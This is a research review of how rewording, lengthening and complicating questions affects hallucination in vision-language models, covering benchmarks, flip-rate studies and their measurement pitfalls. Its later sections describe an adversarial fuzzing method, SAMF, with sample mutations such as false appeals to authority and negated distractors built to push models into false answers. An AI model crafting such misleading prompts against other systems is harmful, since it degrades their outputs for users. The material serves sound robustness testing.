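# Hallucination in multimodal models when questions are made longer and more complex

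## How a multimodal model answers a question, and what can change when the question grows

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The most common kind, the vision-language model, can caption a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about an X-ray. Its answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. One suspected trigger is the form of the question. A model may answer a short question about a picture correctly, then answer incorrectly when the user asks the same question at greater length, with more clauses, background or demands.

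### From image and question to answer

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the typical design into a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, usually one for each small patch of the picture. The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. A tokenizer cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token also becomes a vector. The system then joins the image vectors and question vectors into one sequence and feeds it to the language model.

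The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and starts again. As a formula, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_L \mid V,T)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(w_t \mid w_{<t},V,T)$$

Here V stands for the image tokens, T for the question, w_t for the token at position t, w_{<t} for the tokens before it, and L for the length of the answer. Every token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far, so a longer question changes the input at every step. An early token also influences all the later ones. The basic procedure has no step for deleting it, so the model can only retract it by writing more.

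The influence of the image relative to the text is not fixed. A mechanism called attention gives numerical weights to the tokens already in the sequence, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the next prediction. The image attention share is the fraction of the total weight given to image tokens. The model has also learned in training which words tend to follow which, and which objects tend to occur together. Such a learned pattern is called a language prior.

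Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, describe a captioning error that fits the preceding text much better than the image. A model described a photograph as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the photograph contained no fork. When the researchers predicted objects from the image alone, they got bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. When they predicted the last word of the caption from the preceding words alone, "fork" was the top prediction.

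A multimodal model acquires both its skill and its prior during training. Fu and colleagues describe three stages, in which the model learns first to predict image captions, then to respond to instructions, and finally to favour the responses that people or other AI systems preferred. One aim of the last stage is to reduce hallucinations.

### False statements and stray ones

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with a loaf of bread on a cutting board, a cup and a bowl of red apples. There is no knife in the picture. The user asks "Is there a knife on the table?", and the right answer is no.

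*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in a vision-language model as text that is inconsistent with the image or with established world knowledge. It sorts conflicts with the image by level. "There is a knife beside the bread" would be an object-level error, "The apples are green" an attribute-level one, and "The cup stands on the cutting board" a scene-level one, because it misstates the relation between two objects that are in the image. The survey's example of a conflict with world knowledge is a model that mistook a picture of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids.

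The image neither supports nor contradicts some statements. For example, "The knife is in the drawer" could be true, but the photograph shows no open drawer. From here on, a hallucination means any statement in the answer that is not supported by the image, or by established fact where the question is about facts. This report counts hallucinations by claim, meaning one checkable statement. A grader who marks only contradictions will find fewer errors in the same answer.

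An answer can also drift from the question, which means it includes content that does not bear on what the user asked, whether or not that content is true. Asked about the knife, a model might reply "The table holds a bowl of red apples", which is true but irrelevant. The answer "Yes, there is a knife next to the bread" is relevant but false, and "A vase of tulips stands by the cup" is both irrelevant and false.

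Much of the literature on text-only models calls both faults hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) lists "instruction inconsistency" as a subtype, with the example of a model that answered a question when the user wanted it translated. The taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) includes output of the wrong length, format or tone. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable responses to a query. In its example, a user wants to know when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated. A reply with the correct date and no opponent counts as a mild hallucination. A worse one is the reply that Biden secured the Democratic nomination in 2019, which the paper presents as a failure to address the question. That reply is also untrue (he secured it in 2020), but the single label doesn't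 distinguish the two faults.

This broad use of "hallucination" causes a problem when studying long questions. The suspicion is that long questions make answers wander, and that wandering leads to false claims. If wandering counts as hallucination by definition, the second part of that suspicion is true before anyone runs an experiment. If a true but irrelevant statement is instead called drift, and a missing part of the answer is called an omission, experiments can test whether drift leads to hallucination.

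### What "longer and more complex" can mean

The kitchen question can grow in quite different ways.

| Version | Wording | What the rewrite changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | Is there a knife on the table? | Nothing |
| Reworded | Would you be able to tell me whether a knife is anywhere to be seen on the table? | The words, with the meaning intact |
| Padded with context | My sister baked this bread this morning and six guests are coming at noon, so I am getting the kitchen ready. Is there a knife on the table? | Adds background with no bearing on the answer |
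| Split into several demands | List everything on the table, say where each thing is and what people use it for, and tell me whether there is a knife. | Adds sub-questions and a request for detail |
| Given a false premise | Someone has just cut the bread with the knife on the table. Is its handle wooden or metal? | Takes for granted a knife that the image does not show |

The picture shows no knife, whichever row the question comes from. The right reply to the version with the false premise is that there is no knife in the picture.

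A rewording keeps the question's meaning and adds no content, whatever its length. The rewording in the table has more than twice as many words as the original question but adds no demands. The other three are lengthened questions, which add words, clauses, context or demands without changing the correct answer to the original question.

Word count is easy to measure but is a poor guide to difficulty. Prompt complexity is different from length. It is how much a question requires the model to parse or satisfy. Nested clauses raise it ("Is there, on the table at which the people who live here eat, a knife?"), as do sub-questions, constraints on the form of the answer, and premises. Irrelevant context adds many words but hardly any complexity beyond the work of setting it aside. A shorter question can also be more complex. "What colour is the knife?" is two words shorter than the original question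 but contains the false premise that there is a knife.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built this contrast into HalluScope, a benchmark introduced in *When Prompts Override Vision*. For an object that would fit the scene but is absent, one question is whether the object is there, and another is about one of its attributes, such as "What is the color of the chair?" for a picture without a chair. Such a comparison can change the question's premise while barely changing its length.

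Requests for detail complicate comparisons because they change what counts as a good answer. The split version of the kitchen question calls for a point-by-point answer, with separate claims about each item, so a model that lists what is on the table has done what the user wanted. The same list is drift in response to the padded version, which still needs only a one-word answer. Ordinary rewrites also tend to change several things at once. If a model passes on the original question but fails on the split version, the cause could be the number of sub-questions, the request for detail or the added length.

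### Two ways of counting errors

Chen and colleagues divide the tests into those that restrict the answer, mostly to yes or no or multiple choice, and those that let the model write freely. The best-known test of each type is about objects.

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, comes from Rohrbach and colleagues and works on free descriptions. The software splits a caption into words, reduces plurals to singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to 80 object categories from MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with human labels. "Player" becomes "person", and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The software then compares the result with the objects that annotators had outlined in the image or named in captions of their own. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources. MSCOCO outlines only dining tables, for instance,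 while people write "table" for a coffee table as well, and people's captions in turn leave out much of what is in a scene. Two scores follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

One caption in the paper reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph has no bench. One of the caption's three objects is false, so CHAIR_i is 0.33. The caption's only sentence contains that object, so CHAIR_s is 1.

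*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes CHAIR as still widely used for multimodal models. But CHAIR covers only 80 object categories, which include knives, cups, bowls and apples but not bread or cutting boards. It also doesn't check color, so a caption that mentions green apples would pass even if the apples in the image were red. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) also objected, in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, that CHAIR scores shift with the length of the caption and the wording of the instruction, even between instructions that mean much the same.

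Their alternative, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), replaces the free description with yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The kitchen question is of this type. The usual version of POPE has 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. POPE selects the absent objects in one of three ways. Random sampling takes any absent object, popular sampling takes the absent objects most frequent in the dataset, and adversarial sampling takes those that most often occur together with the objects in the picture. A knife would be a likely adversarial choice for a table with a cup and a bowl on it. Because half of the correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes gets only 50% accuracy, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is still about 67%. This is one reason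 to check the share of yes answers as well.

Some of POPE's labels are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the questions labelled yes should have been labelled no, and that another 13.8% had no clear answer. For the questions labelled no, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of several models. Many of the models also scored above 90% on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for faster visual question answering. POPE marked as wrong 234 answers that its system gave after a single view of the image. On the corrected labels, 137 of these answers were right, and another 41 belonged to questions that Neuhaus and Hein had removed as ambiguous.

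An experiment that asks short and long versions of a question about the same images scores both against the same faulty labels, so the faults don't necessarily favour either version. They still make the comparison less clear, because a model that changes from the right answer to a wrong one gains a point if the wrong answer matches the label.

Researchers count different things in the two tests. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucination, while the claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated. *RLHF-V* (2023) defines equivalent rates for objects. Its answer-level rate is the number of answers with a false object divided by the number that mention any MSCOCO object, and its second rate is the number of false object mentions divided by all object mentions. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026)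 still reports both. When every answer is a bare yes or no, the two rates are equal because each answer makes one claim.

These measures can give different results for longer answers. Suppose the model replies to the kitchen question, "No. The table holds a loaf of bread, a cup, a bowl of apples and a napkin," but there is no napkin. A yes/no scorer marks the answer correct, and CHAIR misses the error because napkins are not among its categories. A grader who checks every claim finds one false claim in five, so the claim-level rate is 20%, while an answer-level measure counts the whole answer as hallucinated. If the model added ten true statements, the claim-level rate would fall and the answer-level result would stay the same. A finding that long questions "increase hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rate rose.

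A longer question could lead to a false answer in three ways. It may draw a longer answer, with more claims that can be wrong. The added text may weaken the influence of the image on each token, so that the model relies more on its language prior and mentions a knife beside the bread when the image shows none. Or the question may contain a false premise that the model builds on, as when it is asked about the missing knife's handle and answers, "The handle is wooden." Rewriting a question to make it longer can have several of these effects at once.

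## How much answers change when a question is only reworded

A model that fails on the long version of a question might also have failed on a different short version. Before attributing the failure to added length, an experimenter needs to know how often the answer changes when the question is reworded with nothing added. Several groups have measured this, mostly with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because those answers are easy to compare.

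### Ten rewordings of one question

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, told a language model to reword each benchmark question in ten ways without changing its meaning. They gave vision-language models all the versions of a question with the same image, and turned off random sampling so that identical input always produced an identical answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

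The researchers measured the spread of answers to each question with entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$$

Here p_a is the share of versions to which the model gave answer a. If the model gives the same answer to the original and all ten rewordings, H is 0. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.30 if ten answers match and one differs, and would be 0.69 if the answers were split evenly between two. A question counts as stable only if H is exactly 0.

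The main test used Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 samples that pairs each question with two images that have different answers. The model gave the same answer to every rewording of the question for 67% of samples. For 55%, it also kept that answer through 27 small changes to the image, such as a shift of a few pixels or a 30-degree rotation.

These percentages count a question if at least one rewrite changed the model's answer, so they are higher than the rate for a single rewrite. Rosenfeld and colleagues report both rates for the image changes. An individual change altered this model's answer only 7% of the time, but 36% of images had at least one change that did. A test that compares one short question with one long one should use the rate for a single rewording as its baseline.

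Instability was also concentrated in questions that were hard for the model. Its accuracy was 78.7% overall and 85% on the samples that were stable under rewording, which implies about 66% on the unstable ones. Guessing between two answers would give 50%.

### Paraphrased questions about chest X-rays

In a larger test, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), GPT-4 paraphrased 26,850 questions about chest X-rays. GPT-5-mini then removed any paraphrase whose correct yes-or-no answer could differ from the original's for some X-ray, which left 92,856. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini's verdict on 458 of 500 question-paraphrase pairs, so a few of the remaining paraphrases may still change the question's meaning.

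The flip rate is how often a paraphrase changes the answer between yes and no. The main results cover X-rays from the United States (MIMIC-CXR), Spain (PadChest) and Vietnam (VinDr-CXR).

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 3.3% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 4.2% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
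| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | – | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-5-mini, 500 hardest questions | 19.3% | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 500 hardest questions | 22.8% | – | – |

The last two rows are not comparable with the others because Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the 500 questions on which the most models flipped, which partly explains the high rates. Still, GPT-5-mini gave opposite answers to pairs of questions that it had rated as equivalent when it served as the judge.

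All the models flip, but their ranking is less certain. In the table, MedGemma-4B flips less often than MedGemma-27B on the American X-rays, but in an appendix to the same paper, the smaller model's rate is 15.6% and the larger one's is 8.1%. The rates also depend on how flips are counted. When the researchers counted questions with at least one flip, MedGemma-4B's rate was 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% for those with five. When they counted each paraphrase separately, its rate in the appendix was 4.8%.

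How often answers changed depended heavily on the type of paraphrase. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6–8% of answers. Rearranging the sentence changed 10–15%. Small changes in how the question asked about presence or absence, such as turning "Is there X?" into "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?", changed the most answers, 25–35%.

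These categories do not separate long paraphrases from short ones, so they cannot show whether longer paraphrases flip the answer more often. In all five flips that the paper prints as examples, the paraphrase is longer than the original. For instance, "Can you see cardiomegaly?" drew a yes, while "Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette?" drew a no. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate flips, and without a matching list of paraphrases that did not change the answer, they are weak evidence about the effect of length. Most of the longer versions are also more formal.

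A question's formality can affect the answer separately from its length. Sadanandan and Behzadan examined MedGemma-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features. One feature was strongly active for formal questions and nearly inactive for casual ones. "Is X present?" produced activations of 280 to 340, while "Can you see X?" produced 0 to 50, although the casual version is one word longer. The researchers then took 158 cases where a paraphrase had flipped the answer and removed the difference in this feature between the original and the paraphrase. On average, this undid 45% of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, and it fully reversed 23 of the flips. An experimenter who lengthens questions by making them sound more clinical could therefore mistake an effect of tone for an effect of length.

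### Eight ways to ask about a colour

Other models changed their answers less when the question was reworded. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used images with altered colours, such as a blue banana. The image supports "blue" and the language prior favours "yellow", so a switch to "yellow" is a hallucination. They asked about 100 images in eight ways, starting from "What color is the banana?"

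Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 81.7% of samples had the same result for all eight phrasings. On average, a reworded question had the same result as the original 93.9% of the time. The rate was similar for the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B, at 93%.

InternVL2-26B was less stable, with an average agreement of 80%. It favoured the colour in the image in only 55–57% of samples on two phrasings, "Can you tell me the color of the banana?" and "Describe the color of the banana in the image.", compared with more than 76% on the others. Length does not explain the drop. Those two phrasings have nine words each, but there was no such drop on "What is the color of the banana shown here?", which also has nine, or on the longest phrasing, "Looking at the image, what color would you say the banana is?", which has twelve.

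The drop may be partly due to how the researchers scored the model, which was to compare the scores of "blue" and "yellow" as the next word of the answer. A colour is a natural first word after "What color is the banana?", but if the question starts with "Can you tell me", the model might well begin with "Yes" or "The". The comparison would then be between two words that it was not about to write. Checking complete answers would show whether InternVL2-26B gave the wrong colour more often.

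### Rewording the instruction

Benchmark questions usually come with an instruction about how to answer, and changing that instruction can change the results too. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested 61 instructions on ten models, keeping the question, answer options and image or video fixed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% for some models and instructions. When they repeated the runs of the open models on one benchmark, MMStar, the standard deviation was below 0.3 percentage points, so chance variation between runs explains little of the difference.

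The 15% figure is too high an estimate for rewording alone, because many of the instructions add content. One tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details. Another says there is a 25% chance that option A is correct.

The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive to changes in the instruction than the eight open ones. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this to closer attention to what the instructions mean. They also compared each model's score with the simplest instruction to its average over all instructions, leaving out the best and worst tenth. On MMStar, more elaborate instructions hurt the small open model InternVL2.5-1B, which scored 50.0% with the simplest instruction and 43.6% on average. They slightly helped GPT-4o, which scored 53.5% with the simplest instruction and 55.5% on average.

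### Why average accuracy can hide changed answers

In some tests, rewording questions has almost no effect on accuracy. *OpenView* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,155 multiple-choice questions about what probably lies outside the frame of a picture. Joint accuracy is the share of responses in which both the chosen option and the explanation are right. After another model rephrased every question, GPT-5's joint accuracy fell from 59.74% to 59.57%, GPT-4o's fell from 55.06% to 53.51%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 49.53% to 52.99%.

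GPT-5 got 690 questions right before rephrasing and 688 after. It got seven fewer right on questions about the general setting, but five more right on questions about what the camera would show if it turned. At least twelve results therefore changed, and the true number could be much higher, because gains and losses can also cancel out within each of these two question types. After rephrasing, GPT-5 chose the correct option twelve fewer times, but more of its correct choices came with an acceptable explanation, so its score fell by only two.

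The cancellation is simple to write down for yes-or-no questions. Let b be the share of questions on which a rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one, and c the share on which it turns a wrong answer into a right one:

$$\text{share of answers changed}=b+c\qquad\text{change in accuracy}=c-b$$

If rewording changes 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, a fifth of the answers change and accuracy stays the same. With more than two options, more answers can change, because the model can also swap one wrong option for another.

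In a study of pathology models, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of the four systems, but it changed the answers to 8–23% of the items.

A changed answer can mean that rewording the question produced a hallucination or removed one, and a flip rate counts both cases in the same way. Suppose there is no knife on the kitchen table. If a model correctly says no and then says yes when the user rewords the question, the rewording has produced a hallucination. If it says yes first and no to the rewording, the rewording has removed one. Some images are also ambiguous. Sadanandan and Behzadan give the example of an unclear shadow on an X-ray, where "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" might reasonably draw different answers.

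A stable answer can still be wrong. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a flip rate of 14.6% on 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When the researchers trained the model only to answer paraphrases consistently, it learned to give the same answer to every question, so they had to reward correct answers as well. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) shows a similar problem with pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions in almost 47% of pairs, for example by denying both that two things were the same and that they were different.

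A model can also be stable because it makes little use of the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images, MedGemma-27B kept the same answer on 85% of questions about whether a finding was present, and MedGemma-4B on 66%. The larger model's flip rate on these questions was about half the smaller one's, 9.4% against 18.2%, so some of its consistency may have come from its language prior. SlideChat, the most stable of the four pathology systems, lost no accuracy when the researchers removed the slide or substituted the wrong one.

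The distinction between right answers that turn wrong and wrong answers that turn right matters most when an experiment begins with questions that the model has already answered correctly. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a harmless rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, it still gets 80 right. But an experimenter who kept only the 80 questions with correct answers would see ten failures and no gains, and accuracy would seem to fall from 100% to 87.5%. Lengthening the questions would produce the same apparent drop, even if the added words had no effect beyond that of rewording. To allow for this, the experimenter needs to reword the same 80 questions without adding content, and count only the failures from lengthening that exceed those from rewording.

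## Tests that lengthen or complicate questions about images

The best test of a longer question changes only the wording of the question, not the image or the correct answer, and includes a plain rewording for comparison. Most experiments that come close to this design measure accuracy, which counts hallucinations together with other errors, such as overlooking a knife that is in the image.

### Helpful and unhelpful context

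In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rewrote questions from three existing benchmarks in four ways without changing the images. They replaced words with synonyms, rephrased the question as a different kind of person might ask it, added relevant context, or added irrelevant context. GPT-4V wrote the context when given the image. Relevant context describes the image in a way that should help the model without giving away the answer. Irrelevant context also relates to the image but doesn't help with the question.

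Another model, InternVL-2, checked whether the original answer was still correct. If a rewrite failed this check five times, the researchers kept the original question, so the rewritten sets may contain some unchanged questions.

The table shows the average accuracy of the nine models tested, calculated from their individual scores. SEEDBench and MMBench are multiple-choice tests, and MME asks yes-or-no questions.

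| Version of the question | SEEDBench | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Synonyms | 70.2% | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Rephrased | 70.0% | 80.3% | 78.8% |
| Relevant context added | 72.3% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Irrelevant context added | 69.3% | 78.1% | 69.3% |

Relevant context raised accuracy and irrelevant context lowered it, although both made the question longer, so length alone doesn't explain the losses. Length could still do some harm, because GPT-4V's descriptions may have supplied details that a weaker model had missed, and those details could have helped more than the extra text hurt.

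On the multiple-choice tests, irrelevant context lowered average accuracy only slightly more than rewording did. The drop was 2.4 percentage points on SEEDBench and 3.3 on MMBench, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 for synonyms and rephrasing. On MME, irrelevant context lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points, and all nine models did worse. Synonyms lowered it by 4.9 points, but most of that drop came from Qwen-VL-Chat, which fell from 74.4% to 39.3%. Without that model, the average drop was 1.1 points.

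Yang and colleagues suggest that longer text influences models more than changes to words or sentences do. This doesn't explain why performance dropped so much more on yes-or-no questions than on multiple-choice ones. One possible explanation is that a description full of objects makes a model more likely to say yes. Comparing the share of yes answers before and after the rewrite would show whether this happened.

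The rephrased questions are also an imperfect control. In the paper's example of the method, "How does photosynthesis work?" becomes a researcher's question about the differences between light-dependent and light-independent reactions, which has a different answer. InternVL-2 was supposed to catch such changes in meaning, but any it missed would make rewording look more harmful than it is.

The losses were much larger when Yang and colleagues changed the question and the image together. On MM-Vet, a test with free-form answers, adding irrelevant context to the question and an extra object to the picture lowered GPT-4o's score from 73.9% to 43.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70.8% to 26.1%. The added text may account for only part of these losses. On MME, adding an object to the images without changing the questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 77.6% to 71.0%, while adding only irrelevant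 context lowered it to 73.4%.

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety and reliability tests, also has a misleading scenario, which puts related but distracting text before the real question or asks about objects that are not in the image. GPT-4o answered 43.2% of these questions correctly, GPT-4V 52.2% and CogVLM 26.2%. In the distraction scenario, which includes red boxes drawn around irrelevant objects in the image, GPT-4o scored 57.8%.

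These low scores, and the differences between scenarios, reflect both the effect of the added material and the difficulty of the underlying questions. The researchers filled each scenario with the 500 questions that three other models had found hardest. GPT-4o did even worse, at 25.3%, on a set of difficult questions with nothing misleading added.

### A few extra descriptive words

Even a short addition to a question can lower accuracy. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added descriptive details to 1,000 human-written questions. They changed "Is the cat sitting inside the bag?" to "Is the black cat sitting inside a blue bag?" using what they call visual modifiers, which describe features such as colour and shape. Another version used a relational modifier, which describes position, to ask whether the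 cat was sitting in the bag next to the window.

They based these additions on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. According to Grice, people who cooperate in a conversation say what they believe to be true, give the right amount of information, stay relevant and speak clearly. The extra details break these rules, usually by giving more information than the question needs. People can generally still understand such a question, though with more effort.

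GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a set of modified questions, and each model then answered all three sets. To check that the additions had not changed the correct answer, the researchers also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answer the modified questions.

On yes-or-no and numerical questions, accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of answering model, model that wrote the modifiers, and type of modifier. The exception was GPT-4o, which improved by 0.3% on questions with visual modifiers from Claude. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the largest loss, 13.1%, on questions to which it had added relational modifiers itself. GPT-4o scored answers to open-ended questions by how closely they matched people's answers, and these scores fell by 2.0% to 8.7%.

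Shah and colleagues tested the yes-or-no and numerical results with McNemar's test, which checks whether the difference between the number of answers that went from right to wrong and the number that went from wrong to right is larger than chance would explain. Most of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant. The exceptions were GPT-4o on the questions it had modified itself, and both GPT-4o and Claude on the questions Claude had modified.

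Modifiers written by Gemini did the most harm to all three models, and those written by Claude did the least. Shah and colleagues suspect that Claude added less detail, but they did not identify what made some modifiers harder than others. Counting the added words would be a useful first check. Some of the added details could also have been wrong. If the bag in the picture is grey, "Is the black cat sitting inside a blue bag?" contains a false premise, and a model could reasonably answer no. The check by human workers should have removed the clearest of these cases.

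Shah and colleagues had no control group of questions that they reworded without adding details. Losses of 1% or 2% are about the size that Yang and colleagues found for rewording alone, so rewording might explain them. Losses above 8% are harder to explain that way.

### A search for harmful rewrites

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) lengthens questions the most. It introduces a benchmark called UniHall and a method for altering its questions and images called Self-Adaptive Multimodal Fuzzing (SAMF). Fuzzing is a software testing technique in which engineers feed a program many automatically altered inputs to find those that make it fail.

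UniHall has 2,170 image-question pairs, 900 with yes-or-no questions and 1,270 with open-ended ones. It covers three kinds of error. Object-level errors concern what is in the image, and knowledge-level errors include made-up facts and references. Instruction-level errors include agreeing with a user's false claim and answering a question that has no answer, such as "What is the last digit of pi?"

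SAMF changes the text in five ways, which Zhou and colleagues call mutations and rank from easy to extreme. The examples below apply these mutations to the question about the kitchen table, which has no knife on it.

| Text mutation | Rank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Easy | The bakery on the corner opens at seven and closes on Mondays. Is there a knife on the table? |
| Stacked constraints | Common | Use only what is visible, do not guess, and base your answer on this image alone. Is there a knife on the table? |
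| Complicated syntax | Medium | Is there, if one considers the table that stands in this kitchen, a knife on it? |
| Negated distractor | Hard | This is not a butcher's counter covered in knives. Is there a knife on the table? |
| Appeal to authority | Extreme | A professional chef has studied this photograph and sees a knife. Is there a knife on the table? |

These mutations test different things. Irrelevant context mainly adds length, and complicated syntax mainly adds complexity. The negated distractor mentions an idea and then rejects it, but Zhou and colleagues expect the idea to influence the model anyway. The appeal to authority can point directly to the wrong answer. If the model then answers wrongly, the cause may be the chef's supposed authority, and a shorter appeal might have had the same effect.

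Fuzzing raised the average length of a prompt from 122 to 2,042, and the longest reached 29,086. The paper doesn't give a unit, but these figures are almost certainly in characters. The shortest original prompt has a length of 18, but one of the sample questions, "What color is the car in the image?", has only eight words, and the software's limit on prompt length, 80,000, is in characters. An average fuzzed prompt would then have roughly 350 words, compared with about 20 before.

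SAMF can use up to five text mutations and five image mutations at once, each at one of five strengths. Each combination is called a policy. For each type of error and question format, the software uses 20% of the benchmark to search for the policy that produces the most hallucinations.

One version of the search uses a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. It starts with 1,024 policies and tries each on four questions. It then runs 16 more trials, each time choosing the policy i with the highest value of

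$$\hat{\mu}_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_i}}$$

Here μ̂_i is the policy's average hallucination score so far, n_i is the number of times the software has tried it, t is the current step number, and c sets how strongly the search favours policies with few trials. Finally, the software tests the three best policies on all the questions set aside for the search and keeps the winner. A simpler version, which Zhou and colleagues call heuristic, starts with one random policy and makes small changes to it, keeping those that do at least as well.

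Zhou and colleagues tested 38 models and model variants on the original questions, but only four with fuzzing. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models are the newest in the experiments described here. The table gives the generic hallucination rate (GHR), the share of answers that the scoring system marks as hallucinated.

| Model | Original questions | Dynamic | Heuristic search | Reinforcement learning |
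|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 39.8% | 49.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 34.3% | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | – | 48.9% | 51.3% |

The two gaps are there because the paper prints identical results for Gemini 3 Flash in the Dynamic setting and Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning, and at least one of these must be a mistake. The paper's text also gives GPT-5.2's rate on the original questions as 28.2%, but its tables consistently give 27.68%. According to the tables, the Dynamic setting raised GPT-5.2's rate by 6.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 6.8.

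Zhou and colleagues contrast the Dynamic setting with their adaptive search but do not specify which mutations the setting used. They report an overall rate of 34.3% for GPT-5.2 in this setting, but weighting the model's rates for the three categories by the number of questions in each gives about 36%. The increases are similar for the three models with usable figures, but their exact size is uncertain.

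### Why longer questions may not explain the rise

The clearest obstacle to attributing errors to the questions is that SAMF changed the images too. It can surround a picture with stickers, logos or text, blur it, change its style, or add copies and unrelated images. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly said that a picture contained no car, but answered incorrectly after SAMF added negated distractors to the question and changed the picture's style. Either change could have caused the error, or it may have taken both. The image changes could be important, since in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one extra object in the image harmed GPT-4o's performance more than irrelevant text did.

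Zhou and colleagues do not report results for individual mutations, or for the text and image mutations separately. We therefore can't tell whether irrelevant context had any effect, or whether appeals to authority and altered pictures caused most of the effect. To find out, they would need to test each text mutation on the original images. They could then compare irrelevant context with an appeal to authority of the same length.

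SAMF chooses policies because they make models fail, so the heuristic and reinforcement learning results show how badly a model can do when someone looks for its weaknesses. They don't estimate how often it would fail on the long questions people ordinarily ask. The search can also choose different mutations for different models, so the models may not have faced equally hard tests.

The results differ by category in ways that a simple effect of length would not predict. With reinforcement learning, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22.6% to 58.8% on object-level questions but barely changed on knowledge-level questions, from 19.2% to 18.3%. On questions that it should have refused to answer, the rate fell from 85.5% to 22.5% with reinforcement learning and to 16.5% with the heuristic search.

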